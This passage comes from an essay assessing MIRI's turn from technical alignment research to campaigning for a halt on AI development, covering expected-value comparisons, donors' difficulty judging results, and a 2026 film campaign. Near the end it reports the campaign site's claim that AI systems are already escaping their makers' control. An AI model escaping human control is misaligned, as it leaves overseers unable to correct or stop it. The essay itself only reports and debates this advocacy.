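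MIRI's comparison shows which outcome would be safest if the world reached it. To decide what to campaign for, an organisation also has to consider how much it can raise each outcome's chances. Suppose doom is 90% likely without an agreement, 30% likely with a slowdown and 5% likely with a halt. Raising the chance of a halt by one percentage point then adds 0.85 points to the chance of survival, and doing the same for a slowdown adds 0.6. Campaigning for the slowdown would be better if the same money could raise its chances at least one and a half times as much, which is easy to believe of a plan that lets companies stay in business. But for someone who thinks alignment is so hard that a slowdown would leave the risk at 80%, the money would have to raise its chances at least eight and a half times as much. Two groups could therefore agree completely about what is politically achievable and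 still run different campaigns because they disagree about the technology.

### Whether donors can tell if it is working

Several critics thought that MIRI's change of direction would do harm. One predicted that it would fail to gain political influence but succeed in discouraging people from technical research, so there would be no halt and fewer new researchers. Nobody seems to have measured whether MIRI's campaign has this discouraging effect, and testimony about the 2022 post is too mixed to help much. The critic's concern is more serious if MIRI persuades many talented people that research is futile than if most of its audience would never have done any.

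Other critics complained that they couldn't assess MIRI's results. One reader said its end-of-year update for 2024 gave unusually few details of what the organisation had done, and asked why anyone should choose it over other groups working on AI risk. A member of the communications team admitted that the update was light on details. Staff had spent most of the year hiring, training, moving to a larger office and starting long projects, and the employee thought donors could reasonably wait for the next year's appeal.

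The next year's appeal listed more, including the book, interviews that millions of people had seen and testimony to a committee of Canada's House of Commons. But a reader still wanted to know what MIRI had spent on each project, which had succeeded and how anyone could tell. The reader suspected that MIRI was hiding work it considered dangerous. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, answered that secrecy wasn't the reason. He said MIRI wanted the freedom to try many unusual things that each had a small chance of working, so it appealed to donors who would accept many failures for an occasional great success. He said people who wanted to buy a specific result should probably give less.

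The reader replied that other charities with changeable plans manage to answer such questions. Sabien then gave his own opinion, which he distinguished from MIRI's. He counted the institute's older theoretical work on the nature of intelligent agents and the book as clear successes. He thought the large research push had been the right bet at the time but had produced essentially nothing. He added that people at MIRI seem to be "actually pretty calibrated" when they estimate a project's chance of working.

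MIRI could answer much of the complaint by publishing the record behind that last claim. A donor can't check a p(doom) in time for it to be useful, but she could check whether about a fifth of the projects MIRI gave a 20% chance of success had worked. She would need forecasts written down in advance and a definition of success that didn't change afterwards. Such a list would help an organisation that makes high-risk bets more than a cautious one, because it could show that it had failed about as often as it expected. Sabien's judgement of which projects succeeded isn't a substitute, since he works at MIRI and the book was meant to change what governments do.

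Evidence about the book's effect on governments is still thin. MIRI reported that several members of Congress had told its staff the book influenced their thinking, but acknowledged that it did not yet know how much of this would lead to action. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (September 2026) recalled in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that Representative Brad Sherman had held the book up in a congressional chamber that January. These are signs that politicians have noticed the argument. MIRI had planned to hire someone to measure which messages work, which suggests that it also wanted better evidence.

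MIRI's latest campaign has run into the same difficulty. In November 2026 MIRI and a partner, Don't Panic, released a short film and planned to show it in cinemas and put up advertisements in New York. The campaign's website, *Do not accept*, imitates the terms and conditions that people click through without reading, and its first item asks visitors to accept that AI systems are already escaping their makers' control. On LessWrong, rcc (2026) objected in *rcc's Shortform* that the film never defines superintelligence or explains why it would threaten anyone, so it mostly persuades viewers that extinction would be bad. Another user thought the film was fine because many people already distrust AI companies and know the idea that AI might kill everyone. MIRI could test this fairly cheaply by showing the film in some cities before others and asking people in both groups of cities what they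 think superintelligence is.
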